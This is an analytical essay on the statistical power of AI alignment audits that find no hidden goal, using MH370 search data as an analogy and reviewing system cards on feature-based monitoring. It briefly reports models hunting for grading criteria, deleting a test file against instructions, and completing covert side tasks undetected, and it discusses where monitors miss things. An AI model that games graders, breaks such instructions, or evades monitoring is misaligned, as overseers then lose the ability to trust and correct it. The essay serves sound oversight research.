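A useful record would include the effort spent on broad search and list every lead, even unresolved ones, with the tool that produced it, the effort spent on it and the verdict. For example, suppose that 16 runs of 25,000 tokens include 240,000 tokens of broad search, 120,000 spent on 48 false leads and 40,000 spent on true ones. The false-contact rate is then 0.2 per 1,000 tokens of broad search, and each false lead takes an average of 2,500 tokens to check. This adds half a token of wasted checking for every token of broad search, which cuts the effective detection rate by a third.

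Much of this information may already exist for AuditBench. The agent's instructions are to keep a ranked list of hypotheses and to write a file on each candidate with its evidence and level of confidence. Somebody would still have to read the transcripts and decide which lead the agent was pursuing in each passage. Leads with a common cause would need a shared label.

Future audits should include models with nothing planted, and the auditor should not know how many of these models there are. An agent that has been told that a hidden behaviour exists has no reason to stop looking or to submit an empty list.

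Sham leads would help researchers separate the harm false leads do from a tool's other effects. Researchers could give the agent Petri's summaries of a different model, or replace the honesty vector with a random one of the same size. Nearly all the resulting leads would be false, so if the agent succeeded less often than it does with chat alone, the difference would be an estimate of that harm.

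Repeating the audits with different token budgets would test whether the false confessions only delay the agent. By the rough calculation above, an agent with honesty steering should reach 35.5% success at about 43,000 tokens. If its success rate were still well below that with twice as many tokens, the false confessions would have to be misleading the agent as well as delaying it.

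## What an audit that found nothing can claim when leads were dismissed or left open

An audit can find nothing because the model has no hidden goal, because the scan missed one, or because someone dismissed the lead that pointed to it. The strength of a clean result as evidence therefore depends on the audit's *power*, the probability that it would have found a hidden goal if there was one.

### Multiplying the stages

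Suppose a scan signals a real target with probability 0.8. Somebody then sorts the leads and keeps the right one with probability 0.7, and an investigation confirms it with probability 0.9. The audit finds the target only if all three stages succeed, so its power is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504

or about 0.50. If π is the prior probability that the target is present and S is the power, the probability that it is present after an audit that found nothing is

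π(1 − S) / (1 − πS)

With a prior of 0.2, this gives 0.11. An auditor who used the scan's sensitivity of 0.8 as the power of the whole audit would get 0.05, less than half the correct figure.

Better checking can't raise the power above 0.8, because a target that the scan misses never reaches the later stages. Lowering the probability from 0.2 to 0.01 requires a power of about 0.96, so the auditor needs a better scan, or a second one that misses different targets.

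The product is correct only if the auditor measures each later stage on targets that got through the earlier ones. Suppose half of all possible goals are easy to find, with success rates of 1, 0.9 and 1 at the three stages, and the other half are hard, with rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. The averages are again 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, but the power is 0.57, because most of the goals that reach the later stages are easy ones. Running the complete audit on model organisms avoids this mistake, but the resulting average describes neither kind of goal, since the power is 0.90 for the easy ones and 0.24 for the hard ones. If a goal exists but the audit finds nothing, the chance that the goal is a hard one is nearly nine in ten.

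A plan that finds targets quickly can provide weak evidence when it finds nothing. In the earlier example with a new lead every 12 minutes, the fastest plan confirmed only a third of the real leads. Replacing the 0.9 success rate with one third lowers the power to 0.19 and leaves a 0.17 chance that a target is present. The plan relies on meeting an abandoned target again, and an audit may end before that happens.

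### Leads that nobody checked

Now suppose the auditor picks some leads at random to investigate, without sorting them first, and runs out of time for the rest. The scan and the investigation work as before.

| Share of leads checked | Power | Chance that the target is present after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.14 |
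| All | 0.72 | 0.07 |

These figures assume that the scan produced about as many leads as it would on a model with no hidden goal, so the number of leads is not evidence either way.

In the row for 50%, the remaining 0.14 has three parts. The scan may have missed the target (0.043), the auditor may have checked it and wrongly dismissed it (0.009), or it may be among the unchecked leads (0.086). The unchecked leads account for more than half of the remaining probability. Counting them as cleared would halve the reported chance to 0.07, even though nobody had checked them.

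Auditors seldom choose leads at random, and a good ranking can do much better than chance. A sort that keeps only one lead in ten might still keep the real one 70% of the time. Auditors need to measure that rate, which they can do by mixing known real leads, taken from model organisms, with the ordinary ones and counting how many the sorters keep. If the sorters keep all 29 of 29 known leads, their sensitivity is at least 0.9 with 95% confidence. Rechecking a sample of the dismissed leads is much less informative when there is at most one target. An auditor who rechecks 50 of 500 dismissed leads will miss a wrongly dismissed target nine times in ten.

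### The search for MH370

Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared on 8 March 2014. Satellite data indicated that its flight ended over the southern Indian Ocean, and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) coordinated a sonar search of the seabed there from October 2014 to January 2017. According to the ATSB's *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017), the search covered more than 120,000 square kilometres and did not find the aircraft. Analysts marked 661 areas of interest in the sonar images and sorted them into three classes.

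| Class | Meaning | Contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High interest, to be investigated at once | 2 |
| 2 | Only possibly related to the aircraft | 41 |
| 3 | Unlikely to be related to the aircraft | 618 |

According to ATSB's *MH370*, a fact sheet from July 2015, after a class 1 contact a vehicle first went back with higher-resolution sonar, 35 to 50 metres above the seabed. If the contact still looked promising, the vehicle took photographs from 8 to 10 metres. One of the two class 1 contacts turned out to be a field of rocks and the other an old wooden shipwreck.

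The searchers investigated 82 contacts and ruled out every one. Classes 1 and 2 contained only 43, so at least 39 of the 82 came from class 3. The searchers did not look more closely at the other 579 contacts, 88% of the total. A remotely operated vehicle often needed around five hours per site, so visiting the remaining sites would have taken about 120 days of continuous work, even without travel or bad weather.

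The searchers had good reasons for choosing the 82. Their result would mean very little if they had picked them at random. From earlier crashes, the ATSB expected a debris field at least 100 metres across in each direction and very likely more than 200, so a single isolated object was a poor match. The crew, the contractor's office on shore, the ATSB and an independent sonar expert all reviewed the data. Target-recognition software found no further contacts.

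The ATSB also estimated how well the scan worked. After finding the first shipwreck, the searchers towed the sonar over it four times, at heights of 125 to 200 metres. They concluded that a low-lying debris field 200 metres square would show up on fairly smooth seabed. The wreck served much the same purpose as a model organism. The ATSB's confidence that an analyst would detect such a debris field was over 95% where the data were good, about 70% in difficult terrain and zero in gaps. On the first pass, about 2% of the area was difficult and another 2% had no usable data, so the average confidence was roughly 93%. An autonomous vehicle later filled in some of the gaps.

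These ratings concern detection in the sonar data. They include no separate figure for the chance that analysts would mark the real debris field, put it in class 3 and never return to it. Even a small chance of that would noticeably raise the probability that the aircraft is in the searched area. By November 2016, the search had covered more than 85% of the likeliest flight paths. If we treat this loosely as a prior of 0.85 that the aircraft was in the searched area, a power of 0.95 leaves a 0.22 chance that it is there. That chance rises to 0.25 if sorting would have lost one debris field in a hundred, and to 0.45 if it would have lost one in ten. One in ten is probably too pessimistic for something so large and distinctive, but an auditor who sorts features by their apparent meaning has no such advantage.

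The negative result still helped narrow the search. The ATSB removed the searched areas from its probability map and combined what remained with studies of how the debris found on African and island beaches had drifted. Together with a new analysis of satellite images, this pointed to an area of less than 25,000 square kilometres as the most promising place to search next.

The search for MH370 is still going on. About 7,400 square kilometres remain to be covered under the current contract, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive* (2026). Schuler (2026), in *Ocean Infinity Resumes Search for Missing Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370*, reported in December that the contractor had resumed work. Until somebody finds the aircraft, nobody can be sure that the analysts were right about the 579 contacts.

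### Eleven contacts nobody had analysed

At the end of 2021, the British engineer Richard Godfrey proposed a crash site inside the area already searched. The ATSB asked Geoscience Australia, the government's geological agency, to re-examine the search data within 40 nautical miles of that site. Geoscience Australia's *MH370 Data Review* (2022) identified eleven contacts that the original search had not analysed. Eight were probably geological and three were possibly man-made, but those three were more than 20 nautical miles apart, farther than wreckage from one aircraft would spread. An outside expert in deep-water searches judged that none of the eleven was likely to be the aircraft, and also dismissed four other contacts as sonar noise.

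None of this involved going back to the seabed, and Geoscience Australia noted that verifying the objects would require new data. The eleven are therefore leads dismissed on stated grounds, and nobody has identified them.

The review also shows that careful analysts can leave features unmarked. The reviewers found eleven in 4,900 square kilometres. At that rate, the whole search area would contain about 270 more, compared with the 661 on the original list. This estimate is very rough because the reviewers may have used a lower threshold and the terrain varies.

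An auditor can estimate the number of missed leads better if two people read the same scan separately. Suppose the first marks 40 leads, the second marks 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first reader caught 24 of the second reader's 30, or 80%, so the first reader's 40 leads are probably about 80% of the total, which would be 50. The two lists contain 46 different leads, so about four are on neither list. If some leads are hard for everyone to see, the number missed is higher.

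Geoscience Australia concluded only that a debris field was highly unlikely within the data it had reviewed, which covered 29% of the 17,000 square kilometres requested. For the rest, it had no data, data too coarse to show an aircraft, or no access to another company's results. The reviewed area also contained about 73 square kilometres of gaps and poor data, and some of these patches were large enough to hide the wreckage.

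### Stated and true detection probability

Power also depends on where the target is. A plan's stated detection probability is an average over the possible places, weighted by the planner's prior, while its true one depends only on the effort spent where the target actually is. Hong works out the difference for the two-cell search described earlier, with any prior p above one half for the first cell. Once the total effort E is large enough for the best plan to search both cells, the stated probability is

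1 − 2√(p(1 − p)) × e^(−E/2)

If the target is in the first cell, the true probability is

1 − √((1 − p)/p) × e^(−E/2)

and if it is in the second, the fraction under the root is the other way up. The table uses a prior of 2/3 for the first cell and two units of effort.

| Plan | Effort in each cell | Stated | True, if in the first cell | True, if in the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best according to the prior | 1.35 and 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
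| More effort in the first cell | 1.69 and 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Equal effort | 1 and 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The stated figure of 0.65 is not the true probability in either case. The second plan has a slightly lower stated probability but does better if the target is in the first cell. Hong (2025), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, had already proved that, under mild conditions, for any prior there is another whose best plan has a higher true probability at every moment. Nobody can use this result to choose a better plan, because identifying that other prior requires knowing where the target is. The later paper shows that the only plan certain to maximise the true probability puts all the effort where the target is.

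Equal effort is attractive for reporting a negative result because it lowers the stated probability by only 0.02, raises the worst case from 0.48 to 0.63, and gives a figure that holds whatever the reader believes about the target's location. If targets are harder to detect in one cell, the searcher has to put more effort there to get the same effect.

Average success on model organisms is also a stated probability, and the researchers' choice of organisms is its prior. If the prior chance of a hidden goal is 0.2 and the power is the AuditBench success rate, finding nothing would leave a 0.11 chance of a hidden goal for the easiest type of model (51.3% success) and 0.16 for the hardest (22.2%). A report should therefore give the power for each type of target separately.

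### Dismissed leads in system cards

AI developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* already had a section on the model's internals, including probes for whether it could tell it was being tested. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how researchers sorted their leads.

For that card, Anthropic chose SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and recorded each feature's highest activation on transcripts sampled during training. A transcript became a lead if the activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A Claude-based system then grouped the leads and removed groups in which the feature had responded for an uninteresting reason, such as the model only reading about the concept or writing fiction. After more filtering, people reviewed the most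 concerning groups. In one of the leads they kept, the model searched through files for the grading criteria of its task while a feature for strategic manipulation was active.

The grounds for dismissal are clear and fit what researchers know about false targets. But the description of the method does not include how many transcripts it flagged, how many the sorting removed, how many were read by people, or how often the sorting removes a real case. The number flagged could be large, because if 50 features responded independently, a 1% threshold on each would flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts. Anthropic presents the episodes as case studies and as evidence that the method can be useful, and they are convincing as such without these numbers. Anyone citing the monitoring as evidence that a model has no hidden goal would need them.

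The same card handles uncertain leads better in its study of whether the model knew it was in a test. Researchers translated the activations into text and looked for signs of this in automated audits, leaving out scenarios that mentioned testing. They found signs in 7.6% of the model's turns and none in 83.0%, and listed the other 9.4% as ambiguous. So readers can see that the proportion could be anywhere from 7.6% to 17.0%, even if every clear verdict is right. As a control, the researchers applied the method to about 2,700 turns from 465 transcripts of ordinary coding work and found unspoken signs in only seven. Anthropic warned that false signs might be more common in high-stakes situations, which many of the audits involved.

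In another case, two tools disagreed. The model had deleted a test file after being told not to modify any. The translated activations contained thoughts about a grader at about 10% of tokens, but no SAE feature for grading was active. Anthropic was inclined to trust the translation and suspected that the SAE might be too small to have learned such a feature. That is sensible, and it also means that a clean SAE result is weak evidence when no other tool has been tried, since the SAE may lack the relevant feature.

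Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states in its summary that monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging", openly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. This wording is accurate because it reports only that the monitoring found nothing. The summary gives no detection rate for the monitoring, but it gives a reason to think the rate may have fallen. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, which the company took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

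### What a negative report should contain

Readers need five things to judge how much a negative result should change their minds. The table compares the final MH370 report with the description of feature monitoring in the Mythos Preview card.

| What readers need | MH370 search | Feature monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the scan | Over 95%, about 70% or zero, depending on the data | Not given |
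| Number of leads | 661, in three classes | Not given |
| Share investigated | 82 of 661 | "Most concerning" groups only |
| Grounds for dismissal | Expert review of images, with close-up sonar or photographs for the 82 | Reading about the concept, writing fiction and similar reasons |
| Error rate of the checks | No separate figure in the confidence ratings | Not given |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the ATSB's main task was to establish whether the aircraft was in the search area, while Anthropic was trying out a method. Still, an audit could report all five. The counts take almost no effort to record, and auditors can measure the sensitivity and the error rate on model organisms. The error rate should cover the sorting as well as the final investigation. The audit should list leads left open for lack of time separately from those dismissed for a reason.

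The report should also state the power separately from the prior, so that readers can use their own prior. With a power of 0.50, a reader who gave a hidden goal a 5% chance before the audit would give it about 2.5% afterward, and one who began at 50% would end at 33%.
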